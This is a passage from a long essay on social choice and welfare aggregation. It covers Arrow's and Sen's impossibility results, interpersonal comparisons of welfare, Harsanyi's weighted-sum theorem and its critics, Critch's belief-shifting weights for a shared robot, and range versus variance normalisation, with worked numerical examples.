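Gordienko and colleagues searched through triples of metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but not how often a benchmark with a given set of metrics would have one. Ranking models by their average place avoids cycles but violates independence, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others. On world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models dropped Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5, which it had ranked above. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

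Their more hopeful result concerns restricted domains. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them (41%) the metrics' rankings were single-peaked on every subject, which rules out majority cycles like the one above. Benchmark designers still have to check for single-peakedness each time, because the other 59% of combinations did not meet this condition.

A benchmark also records more than rankings. It measures accuracy as a percentage and time in seconds, and its designer could say how many seconds a percentage point of accuracy is worth. The equivalent for people is a comparison between one person's gain and another's.

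### Why more information about each person is not enough

Arrow excluded comparisons of utility between people from the start, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen argued that this exclusion causes the impossibility. In the case of Peter and Paul, an evaluator who knows only how each of them ranks the policies cannot tell whether a policy takes from the rich or from the poor. The evaluator would also need to know which of them is worse off.

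Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies when the rule uses cardinal utilities, which carry information about how strongly each person prefers one option to another, but can't compare them between people. Suppose a person's welfare is 4 in x and 10 in y. The gap of 6 is large or small only relative to another gap in the same person's welfare, such as the gap between y and a third option. But under independence, the rule can't use a third option when it ranks x and y. Since the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, we could replace 4 and 10 with 0 and 1, or with 50 and 51. The rule can therefore use only the order of the two numbers, which is the case Arrow's theorem covers.

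This argument uses both independence and the lack of comparisons, so giving up either one should help. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, reports that most social choice theorists now draw this conclusion, and therefore hold that comparisons of welfare are sufficient for a good rule but not necessary. The Borda count and relative utilitarianism both do without them. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then adds them up. Baccelli agrees that these rules don't assume comparable welfare, but points out that they compare people in other ways. Relative utilitarianism compares gains as shares of each person's range, and the Borda count compares numbers of options. This seems right to me, because adding up Borda points treats one place in my ranking as equal to one place in yours, even if I barely care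 about the difference and you care a great deal.

Grades are another source of information that Arrow left out. Each person could call every option excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the group could rank the options by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, as Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed with a refined version in 2007. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this possibility. But the method depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good", so a shared scale of grades is in effect a way of comparing levels between people. Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's standards can differ enough, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

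### What each kind of comparison allows

Sen's framework assigns each person a number for each option and specifies which features of these numbers are meaningful. If two sets of numbers differ only in other features, the aggregation rule must rank the options the same way for both.

An earlier step justifies working with outcome vectors at all. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) states the theorem for a rule that handles every possible set of welfare numbers. If the rule ranks two options equally whenever everyone is equally well off in both, and ranks any pair by the welfare levels in that pair alone, then a single ranking of outcome vectors determines how it ranks all options. Rights, promises and the way an outcome came about can count only through their effects on welfare. Blackorby and Bossert defend the requirement of equal ranking by saying that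 an improvement that is better for nobody is an empty gesture. Someone who thinks that rights matter in themselves will disagree, and for that person the reduction fails whatever formula is chosen.

*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a scalar measure represents the ranking if the rule also meets weak Pareto and continuity. Continuity means that small enough changes in welfare leave a strict ranking of two vectors unchanged. Leximin is not continuous, so this result does not cover it.

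In the table below, x is one person's number, a is positive, and the subscript i means that the value may differ from person to person.

| What the numbers mean | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparisons | Any increasing function, different for each person | Only dictatorship (Arrow) |
| Cardinal, no comparisons | aᵢx + bᵢ | Only dictatorship (Sen) |
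| Ordinal, comparable levels | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | Minimum, leximin |
| Cardinal, comparable gains | ax + bᵢ | Weighted sum |
| Cardinal, comparable levels and gains | ax + b | Sum, minimum, and mixtures such as the average less a penalty for inequality |
| Ratio scale, positive numbers, no comparisons | aᵢx | Product, possibly with a different exponent for each person |

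Comparing people's levels of wellbeing allows a rule that favours the worst off, but, as Hall and colleagues note, it also allows one that looks only at the best-off person or the median one. Peter Hammond showed in 1976 that leximin follows if one further condition is added to anonymity, independence and respect for Pareto dominance. The condition applies when a choice affects only two people, they disagree about it, and one of them is worse off than the other whichever option is chosen. The rule must then not decide against the worse-off person. This is a strong condition because it applies even if the worse-off person would gain almost nothing and the other would lose a lot.

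Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that comparable gains lead to the sum. For two people the argument is short. Take (10, 0) and (4, 6), which have the same total. If only gains are comparable, we may add 4 to all of the second person's numbers, which turns the vectors into (10, 4) and (4, 10). By anonymity these are equally good, so the original vectors were too. The same method works for any two vectors with the same total, so only the total can matter, and respect for dominance means that a higher total is better. Without anonymity, each person can have a different weight. (Harsanyi reached a weighted sum by another route, from assumptions about choice under risk.)

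The product rule can be derived by the same argument, with multiplication in place of addition. The options (8, 2) and (4, 4) have the same product. If each person's unit is arbitrary, we can double the second person's numbers without changing the ranking, which gives (8, 4) and (4, 8). Anonymity makes these equally good, so the original two are equally good as well. Baccelli stresses that this rule satisfies independence and makes no explicit assumption of comparability. But a ratio scale has a meaningful zero, as weight and length do, so the percentage by which a person's welfare rises is the same in any unit and can be compared between people. It is hard to say what zero welfare is. Hall and colleagues suggest choosing a benchmark, such as the outcome if a service fails completely, and measuring everyone's gains from there. This relaxes independence slightly, since the ranking of two options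 then also depends on the benchmark.

They illustrate the choice with an electricity grid that can't take all the power that households with solar panels produce. Suppose household i can produce pᵢ and the operator accepts xᵢ, so the household loses θᵢ(pᵢ − xᵢ). If the operator knows every θᵢ, the losses are comparable and it can minimise their sum. If it knows only who suffers most, it can minimise the largest loss. If it doesn't know the θᵢ, it can measure each household's gain relative to a complete cut-off, θᵢxᵢ, and maximise the product of the gains. This equals the product of all the θᵢ times the product of all the xᵢ. The θᵢ multiply every option's score by the same amount, so they don't affect which option is best.

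This neatly avoids depending on something the operator doesn't know, but it does not show that the result is fair. If one household lives on the income from its panels and another hardly notices it, the product does not reflect the difference. An operator who doesn't know how much people lose has reason to look for a rule that doesn't need that information, and also to try to find out.

### The example on other scales

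The main example shows how much depends on these assumptions. In it, A is (10, 0), B is (4, 4), C is (0, 10) and D is (3, 3). Tripling the second stakeholder's numbers leaves A unchanged and changes B to (4, 12), C to (0, 30) and D to (3, 9). Adding 6 to the first stakeholder's numbers instead changes A to (16, 0), B to (10, 4), C to (6, 10) and D to (9, 3).

| Change | Best by sum | Best by product | Best by minimum |
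|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and C | B | B |
| Second stakeholder's numbers tripled | C | B | B |
| 6 added to first stakeholder's numbers | A and C | C | C |

Tripling the second stakeholder's numbers changes the sum's result from a tie to C, because that stakeholder's gains now count three times as much. The product's ranking stays the same, since every option's product triples. The minimum still selects B, but only because of these particular numbers. For example, (2, 2) has a higher minimum than (5, 1), but tripling the second number in each pair gives (2, 6) and (5, 3), and (5, 3) has the higher minimum.

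Adding 6 to the first stakeholder's score for every option doesn't change the ranking by sum, since every total rises by 6. But it makes the first stakeholder look better off, so the option with the highest product and the highest minimum is now C, which does the most for the second stakeholder.

Someone who uses one of these formulas therefore has to defend a claim about the numbers. The sum is justified only if one unit means the same gain for both stakeholders, the minimum only if 4 means the same level of welfare for both, and the product only if both zeros are in the right place. If nobody can defend any of these claims, the choice between B and C depends only on how somebody happened to write the numbers down.

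### Whether anyone can compare two people's welfare

Lionel Robbins made the classic case against comparisons between people in 1932. He argued that we can observe that a person prefers one thing to another, but no observation could settle whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. He concluded that such claims are value judgements and have no place in economics as a science. He did not think that governments should avoid them. He thought it right to treat people as if they were equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as an ethical principle.

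I don't think this is a good reason to refuse comparisons in a decision. Even if Robbins is right that they are ethical judgements, a planner who chooses between stakeholders is already making such judgements. His standard of evidence is also very demanding. I can't directly observe whether I am more satisfied now than I was ten years ago, but I can have good reasons to think that I am. We judge other people's welfare from similar evidence, such as their health, what they say and how they behave. This evidence supports some comparisons much better than others. It is enough to show that a person in severe pain is worse off than one with a mild headache, but not that the pain is seven times as bad.

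Some economists and philosophers have tried to base comparisons between people on preferences alone. John Harsanyi proposed that people have *extended preferences*, which rank lives as well as outcomes. For example, someone might prefer being Ann in one outcome, with Ann's tastes, to being Bob in another, with his. If everyone had the same extended preferences, we could use them to tell who is better off.

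Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman raise two problems for this proposal. People may have different extended preferences, which then have to be combined, and *Aggregating extended preferences* (2017) shows that a version of Arrow's theorem applies to combining them. This is especially awkward because extended preferences were meant to supply the comparisons that avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Greaves and Lederman recommend that defenders of the approach look for ways of combining extended preferences that violate independence. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2018) accepts that extended preferences make sense, but argues that a theory built on them will conflict with the ordinary view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, yield too few comparisons, or have other unattractive consequences. The criticism does not apply to other grounds for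 comparing people, including accounts of welfare that do not reduce it to preferences.

### Rough comparisons

Comparisons of welfare between people don't have to be exact. Sen gave the example of Nero, who according to legend played music while Rome burned. We can say that the fire harmed the other Romans more than it benefited Nero, without knowing how many units of welfare anyone gained or lost. Sen called this *partial comparability*. The evaluator specifies a range of acceptable exchange rates between people's units, and ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher sum of welfare at every rate in the range.

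In the main example, let r be the value of one unit for the second stakeholder, measured in the first stakeholder's units. A then scores 10, B scores 4 + 4r, C scores 10r and D scores 3 + 3r. A is better than B if r is below 1.5, C is better than B if r is above ⅔, and C is better than A if r is above 1.

| Acceptable values of r | What the evaluator can say | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive number | B is better than D | 1 of 6 |
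| 0.5 to 2 | A, B and C are each better than D | 3 of 6 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | A and C are better than B, and all three are better than D | 5 of 6 |
| Exactly 1 | As above, and A and C are equally good | 6 of 6 |

If every exchange rate is acceptable, the evaluator can rank options only by Pareto dominance. But the rates can be useful without being exact. An evaluator who is unsure by a factor of 1.25 in either direction can still rank every pair except A and C, where one stakeholder's gain is exactly the other's loss. This gives claim 3 some support, because if the evidence leaves r somewhere between 0.8 and 1.25, it doesn't justify a scalar measure that places A above C.

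Sen's method is a cautious way of comparing sums, so it will not persuade someone who prefers B because it is more equal. Changing r only changes the weights, and no weighted sum ranks B first, so B does not come first at any value of r.

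## Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

Someone who values equality may see B's failure to come first under any weighted sum as a reason to use another formula. Harsanyi's work suggests instead that B should not come first. He opened his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by conceding that the old idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities had not survived its critics. The economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing it with whatever function fits one's ethical views. Harsanyi's theorem leaves much less freedom. It depends on how people choose between risky options. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the classical work on social welfare, including Arrow's, had left out such choices.

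### The expected-utility axioms

A *lottery* is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person's preferences over lotteries have a simple numerical form if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness* and *transitivity*: the person ranks every pair of lotteries, and the ranking is transitive.
- *Continuity*: if x is better than y and y is better than z, some lottery between x and z is exactly as good as y.
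- *Independence*: x is at least as good as y if and only if a lottery between x and z is at least as good as the same lottery with y in place of x.

This independence condition is unrelated to Arrow's condition of the same name. The usual defence is that the two lotteries differ only if the draw does not produce z, in which case one gives the person x and the other gives y. Continuity rules out absolute priorities, such as those in the lexicographic ranking.

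If a person meets all four conditions, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are cardinal, and we can find them from the person's choices between lotteries alone. We give the person's best outcome a 10 and the worst a 0. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some lottery between those two. In the main example, the first stakeholder's 4 for B means that they are indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. By independence, we can replace every prize in a lottery with its equivalent in chances of the best and worst outcomes. Each lottery then reduces to a chance of the best outcome, and the person prefers the lottery where that chance is higher.

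### The theorem and its proof

Harsanyi supposed that every stakeholder meets these conditions, that society's ranking of lotteries (or an observer's, on society's behalf) meets them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every stakeholder is. This last condition is *Pareto indifference*. It follows that society's utility for any lottery is a weighted sum of the stakeholders' expected utilities, plus a constant. If society also prefers a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive. (Whether rationality requires completeness is a separate dispute, and versions of the theorem exist without it.)

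The proof begins with the vector of expected utilities that a lottery gives the stakeholders. If two lotteries have the same vector, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. Society's utility therefore depends only on the vector.

Next, suppose a coin toss decides between two lotteries. Each stakeholder's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two lotteries. Society also meets the expected-utility conditions, so its utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for the two lotteries. The same holds for any other probabilities. Society's utility must therefore change by the same amount for each extra unit of a stakeholder's utility, whatever the starting point, and that amount is the stakeholder's weight.

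In the main example, a lottery with a ¼ chance of A, a ¼ chance of C and a ½ chance of D gives each stakeholder an expected utility of 4, the same as B. Society must then be indifferent between B and this lottery. If its utilities for A, C and D are 10, 10 and 6, its utility for B must be 8, which is also the sum of the stakeholders' utilities for B. An observer who scores each outcome by its lowest stakeholder utility gives A, C and D scores of 0, 0 and 3, so the lottery has an expected score of 1.5. B scores 4, so the observer prefers it to the lottery, even though every stakeholder considers the two equally good.

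According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, but later writers have given several sound proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if society violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility is still close to a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's argument is the best one for a single scalar measure, and he called its assumptions "almost trivial". Unlike the earlier derivation of the sum, it makes no assumption about whether an evaluator can compare one person's gains with another's. It requires only that each stakeholder and society choose consistently under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every stakeholder is. If these conditions hold, society has a complete ranking that a scalar can represent, so claims 2 and 3 are false for the lotteries in question. Claim 1 remains,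 because the conditions don't determine the weights.

### Why the weights stay open

Each stakeholder's unit is arbitrary, so tripling the second stakeholder's numbers turns a formula such as U₁ + 3U₂ into one with equal weights. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until somebody fixes the units. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) raises this point against the common practice in applied economics of averaging people's utilities and citing Harsanyi in support.

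Even with fixed units, the weights may not be unique. If two people have the same utility for everything, weights of 1 and 3 give the same ranking as weights of 2 and 2. In 1955 Harsanyi accepted that each observer would have a personal set of weights. He later proposed choosing the units so that the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato note that nothing in the theorem justifies this, and they regret that he gave up his earlier view.

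Harsanyi had another argument for equal weights. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, and judges this lottery by extended preferences. If the observer meets the expected-utility conditions, the resulting score is the average of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who did not know which position they would have should not use probabilities at all, and that they would protect the worst-off position instead. It is unclear whether anyone can imagine having another person's preferences well enough to judge such a lottery. The equal chances also do not fix the units of each person's utility, so the problem with U₁ + 3U₂ applies here too.

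### A coin toss between A and C

Both stakeholders prefer a coin toss between A and C (an expected utility of 5 each) to B, so by the Pareto condition society must prefer it too. Society's utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for A and C. Whatever the weights, then, at least one of those two options is at least as good as the toss, and so better than B.

Anyone who ranks B first must reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Fleurbaey makes the more general point in *Assessing risky social situations* that someone who wants the formula to favour equality must give up either the Pareto condition or the expected-utility conditions for society. An egalitarian who gives up the Pareto condition can say that the toss will certainly leave one stakeholder with nothing, and that it doesn't matter that both liked their chances beforehand.

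Peter Diamond rejected the other assumption, independence, in 1967. With equal weights, A and C both score 10, and so does a coin toss between them. By independence, if society is indifferent between A and C, it must also be indifferent between choosing A and tossing the coin. But the toss gives both stakeholders a chance, and A gives the second stakeholder none. Many people think this makes the toss fairer, even though the outcome will be A or C either way. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite a judge who shared this view. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have drawn lots.

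Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he saw no value in such lotteries. He argued that even if chance did make an allocation fair, people have already had their chance in "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which gave them their talents and circumstances. He asked whether it would be morally better to use genetic engineering to redistribute everyone's genes at random, and most people would agree with him that it would not. Another difficulty is that if a toss is better than A, it seems better to toss again after the coin lands on A, and so on for ever.

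Epstein and Segal answer this by applying a formula to expected utilities and giving up independence for society. For two stakeholders, one version is λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 1 it would rank options exactly as the sum does, and lower values of λ penalise inequality in people's chances. This version requires utilities that are positive and comparable between people, though the calculations here still work if a utility is zero.

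| Option | Expected utilities | Sum | Formula with λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss between A and C | (5, 5) | 10 | 75 |
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 50 |
| C | (0, 10) | 10 | 50 |
| B | (4, 4) | 8 | 48 |
| D | (3, 3) | 6 | 27 |

The toss now ranks above both A and C, as Diamond wanted. It also ranks above B at every value of λ, because Epstein and Segal keep the Pareto condition.

Suppose the coin has landed on A. If society evaluates the situation afresh, A scores 50 and a new toss scores 75, so it will toss again. Epstein and Segal say that society should instead evaluate the whole plan, including the half that did not happen. Keeping to the result then gives the stakeholders expected utilities of (5, 5), which scores 75. Tossing again after A, but not after C, gives them (2.5, 7.5), which scores 68.75, so society keeps to the result because the loser has already had a fair chance.

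This avoids the endless tossing, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on what might have happened instead. It works less well against Harsanyi's natural lottery. If birth already gave both stakeholders an equal chance of being the one who benefits from A, another toss adds nothing, and Epstein and Segal's model does not specify whether society should count chances from birth or from the moment of decision. Another way to accommodate Diamond is to include the unfairness in the outcome, so that A after a fair toss is a different outcome from A by decree. Independence then no longer requires society to be indifferent between the toss and the decree, but somebody has to decide which differences in history count. With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, independence would rule nothing out.

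Diamond's objection bears on claim 1, since Epstein and Segal's formula also gives every lottery a single number.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, while the theorem adds up numbers that describe how people choose between gambles, and the two may differ. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the difference with money. If someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to $500 for certain, their utility function has a larger gap between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. That gap only restates the preference for the gamble and is no evidence that the second $500 would add more to the person's happiness than the first. If we squared all the utilities (assuming they are positive), they would still rank every lottery correctly,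 but we could no longer calculate a lottery's utility by averaging the utilities of its prizes.

In the main example, suppose that B gives each stakeholder a welfare of 6, on a scale where their best option gives 10 and their worst gives 0. The stakeholders enjoy taking risks, so each is still indifferent between B and a 40% chance of the best option, which makes their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for B 4. Total welfare is 12 in B and 10 in A, but total utility is 8 in B and 10 in A. A utilitarian about welfare would choose B, while Harsanyi's sum with equal weights selects A or C.

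Harsanyi thought the distinction made no practical difference. Sen had agreed that an observer who satisfies the conditions will choose policies by a weighted sum of these utilities, and Harsanyi replied that refusing to call the utilities welfare only disguises the fact that the observer acts as a utilitarian. He is right about the ranking, because the theorem's conclusion about A, B and C holds whatever we call the numbers. But the label affects whether we should accept the theorem's assumptions. If welfare is something other than utility, both stakeholders prefer a coin toss with an expected welfare of 5 to a certain welfare of 6, so an observer who cares about their welfare has a reason not to follow their preferences, and the Pareto condition is no longer trivial.

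Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives another defense of Harsanyi. Sen's objection depends on "welfare" already referring to a precise quantity, so that it makes sense to ask whether B is really worth 6 or 4. Greaves argues that when the early utilitarians wrote about welfare or happiness, their words did not determine which of several possible scales they meant. If so, Harsanyi made a vague idea precise and showed that the precise version is true, rather than confusing utility with welfare, and his dispute with Sen is about the meaning of a word. Greaves accepts the separate criticism that the theorem supports at most a weighted version of utilitarianism.

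Her argument is persuasive for small differences, such as that between 4 and 5, but less so for extreme gamblers. If someone would stake a comfortable life on a small chance of a slightly better one, most people would say the gamble reflects a liking for risk more than the value of the prize. This suggests that the meaning of "welfare" rules out some scales, even if it does not determine a single one.

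Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. In their view, Sen's argument proves only that utility might not measure welfare, although some critics have treated it as proof that utility doesn't. One could add assumptions under which utility and welfare coincide, but each set of assumptions needs its own defence. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) suggests that Harsanyi's conditions may already supply part of what is needed. It compares his theorem with a later one by Harvey, which derives a weighted sum from a notion of utility that does not rely on gambles, and finds that one of Harsanyi's conditions is strong enough to make the two notions of utility coincide. This helps Harsanyi only if that condition is still plausible once we know how strong it is.

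Even if Sen is right, society's ranking still comes from adding up one number per stakeholder, where each number rises with that stakeholder's welfare but perhaps not in proportion to it. So the trade-off between two stakeholders' interests does not depend on how well everyone else is doing. Ranking outcomes by the minimum welfare violates this, because a small gain to one person counts for nothing if a third person is worse off.

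### Stakeholders who disagree about the facts

So far every stakeholder has agreed on the probabilities. This is reasonable for a roulette wheel, but governments may disagree about what a climate treaty will achieve. Leonard Savage published a theory for such cases in 1954. In his theory, an option specifies what happens in each possible state of the world, but not how likely each state is. A person whose preferences over these options meet Savage's axioms chooses as if they were assigning probabilities to the states and maximising expected utility. Two people can both meet the axioms and still assign different probabilities.

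Suppose an observer combines everyone's probabilities into one set, separately combines everyone's utilities into one function, and then maximises expected utility. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that no rule of this kind can always respect unanimous preferences without making somebody a dictator (claim 4). Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the difficulty remains even if probabilities and utilities are not combined separately. If two people and an observer all meet Savage's axioms, the observer respects the Pareto condition, and the two people agree about at least one pair of options, then the two must have either the same utilities or the same probabilities. This result also supports claim 4 in a strong form because, unlike Arrow's theorem, it applies to a single set of preferences.

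An example with two states shows why. A light will turn red or green. Alice thinks red is 90% likely, and Bob thinks green is 90% likely. The first part of Harsanyi's argument still works, so the observer's score is a weighted sum of Alice's expected utility and Bob's. With equal weights, an outcome under red contributes 0.9 times Alice's utility plus 0.1 times Bob's, while an outcome under green contributes 0.1 times Alice's plus 0.9 times Bob's. The observer would have to judge the same outcome almost entirely by Alice's interests if the light is red and by Bob's if it is green. But in Savage's theory the observer has one utility function for outcomes, whatever the state. Changing the weights does not help, because Alice's weight relative to Bob's will always be 81 times as high under red as under green. The two ratios can match only if Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities or one of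 them has no weight. If they have the same utilities, there is no conflict of interests to weigh, and the observer can average their probabilities.

### Weights that follow the predictions

One response is to let the weights change. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. They disagree about whether its camera will show the cake with a red or green tint, and their probabilities are those given above. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none.

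If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, but no fixed weights make the robot choose it. If r is Alice's share of the weight, giving her the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), whatever the tint. The robot splits the cake if r is between ⅓ and ⅔, and gives the whole cake to the same person every time if r is outside that range. At exactly ⅓ or ⅔ there is a tie, but Critch shows that no way of breaking it gives both parties 27.

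The robot can reach the better policy if it multiplies each party's weight by the probability which that party gave to what the camera shows. Starting from ½ each, a red tint turns the weights into 0.45 and 0.05, which is a ratio of nine to one. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give these scores:

| Tint | Weight on Alice | Weight on Bob | All to Alice | Split | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
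| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

Critch proves this in general. A policy is Pareto optimal by the parties' own beliefs if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities for some starting weights. Each party's expected utility is calculated from that party's own beliefs, and after every observation, weight shifts towards the party that predicted it better. If the parties share beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so the policy maximizes Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

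The shifts can be very large. If Alice assigns twice the probability Bob does to each of ten successive observations, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1,024. Bob will then have almost no say, although he agreed to the arrangement because he expected Alice to lose influence. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have nothing left to learn from one another. In a real negotiation, they might misreport their beliefs to get a better deal. Critch's result does not determine the starting weights, and a policy that ignores Bob from the start can also be Pareto optimal.

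### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The other response questions the Pareto condition. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that unanimous preferences should not bind society when people hold them for conflicting reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, a notice on his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

Suppose, for example, that each side gets 10 from victory, 6 from peace and 0 from defeat, and that each believes it has an 80% chance of winning. Each then expects 8 from war and prefers it to peace. But their actual chances of winning add up to 100%, so at least one side has a chance of no more than 50% and should expect no more than 5 from war. Nobody with a consistent view of the war could think it is better for both sides. An observer who defers to their agreement would be relying on two beliefs,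 at least one of which is false.

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto condition only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that matter to the choice. If the two sides both wanted to settle their dispute with a fair coin, society would have to respect that because they agree about the coin, but it would not have to respect their shared wish for war. With this restriction, and under some technical conditions, society can have a single utility function, which is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and a single probability distribution, which is a weighted average of theirs. An observer who gives both sides equal weight in the sum and in the average would put the chance of victory at 50% and choose peace, which scores 12 against 10 for war. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) continues this line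 of work and discusses other restrictions of the Pareto condition, including some that lead to a set of probabilities for society.

The cake example has the same structure as the war example. The bet gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 whatever the color, while splitting the cake gives them 40. If the same probability of red is used for both, at least one of them can expect no more than 15 from the bet, compared with 20 from half the cake. An observer who follows Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler and weights the two equally would split the cake.

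The better response depends on the formula's purpose. Critch wants to make a shared machine attractive to parties, such as rival states, that could each build their own instead. Each party will judge the contract by its own forecasts, so a promise to shift the weights may persuade them to sign. A planner acting for people who can't opt out has no such reason to carry out a bet that is certain to reduce the total from 40 to 30.

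## Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem and Critch's rule both work with any starting weights, so somebody still has to choose them. That person must decide which parties get a weight, what the weight should depend on, and how to scale each party's gains. Rescaling a party's gains has the same effect as changing its weight.

### Who counts, and for how much

Leaving a party out of the outcome vector gives it a weight of zero. Economists call the right to be included *standing*, and it can matter more than any later choice. An example is the *social cost of carbon*, the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. According to *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon* (Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024), a US estimate can change by a factor of about ten depending on whether people outside the United States have standing.

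We can give the parties that count equal weight per country or per person, or weight them by their stake or bargaining power. Suppose a dam would give 10 million people in one country a gain of 1 each, and 1 million people downstream in another country a loss of 5 each. The dam scores 1 − 5 = −4 if we weight the countries equally and add their average outcomes, but 10 million − 5 million = 5 million if we weight each person equally.

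The sum already reflects that the people downstream have five times as much at stake, since each of them contributes a 5. Giving them extra weight by multiplying by the stake again would count the same fact twice and make the score 10 − 25 = −15. Weighting by stake makes more sense for votes, because a ballot counts the same however much the voter stands to lose. If the downstream country can stop the dam, neither sum may matter much, because that country will want compensation before it agrees.

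### Giving everyone an equal say

Relative utilitarianism fixes the scales by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) call this *range normalisation* and argue for *variance normalisation* instead. This divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the utilities typically lie from their average, so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out. The paper is mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is right and need to compare how much is at stake according to each, but the mathematics is the same for comparisons between people.

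The two methods can disagree. With four new options, P (10, 0), Q (1, 10), R (0, 10) and S (0, 0), range normalisation scales both stakeholders' utilities equally because both run from 0 to 10. Variance normalisation shrinks the second stakeholder's utilities more because they are more spread out, with two options at the top and two at the bottom, while the first stakeholder has one at the top and three at or near the bottom. This is equivalent to multiplying the first stakeholder's utilities by 1.19 and leaving the second's unchanged.

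| Method | Multiplier for the first stakeholder | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Variance | 1.19 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Variance, after removing R | 1.05 | 10.5 | 11.0 | – | 0 |

Q scores highest under range normalisation, and P scores highest under variance normalisation. Nobody has a reason to choose R, because Q dominates it, but removing R makes Q score highest under variance normalisation too. Dominated options can also change the result under range normalisation. If we add T (0, −10), which all four original options dominate, the second stakeholder's range doubles to 20 and their gains count half as much. P then overtakes Q, with a score of 1.5 against 1.1.

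Sen objected in 1970 that range normalisation is one of many even-handed systems, and that we could just as well equalise the gap between each person's average utility and the utility of their worst option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some systems are less even-handed than others. Sen's alternative, for example, treats two people differently when one's utilities are the negative of the other's.

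One argument against range normalisation uses the example of Sophie, who gives a 1% probability to the view that lying is always wrong, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is worth ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. On the first view, nearly all actions are either permissible or forbidden, so the options in almost every decision that involves a lie span its full range. The same options span only a tiny part of the second view's range, because a family is very few people compared with ten billion. Under range normalisation, Sophie should therefore not lie. A person who regards every option as either fine or unacceptable would have a similar advantage over someone who makes finer distinctions.

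Cotton-Barratt and colleagues derive variance normalisation by treating a person's utilities for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. People who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the decision, and their points form a line on which all coordinates are equal. A person's distance from this line can measure their influence. In the example, the second stakeholder's point is (0, 10, 10, 0), the nearest point on the line is (5, 5, 5, 5), and the distance is 10. The first stakeholder's distance is 8.4, and multiplying their utilities by 1.19 makes the two distances equal. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances.

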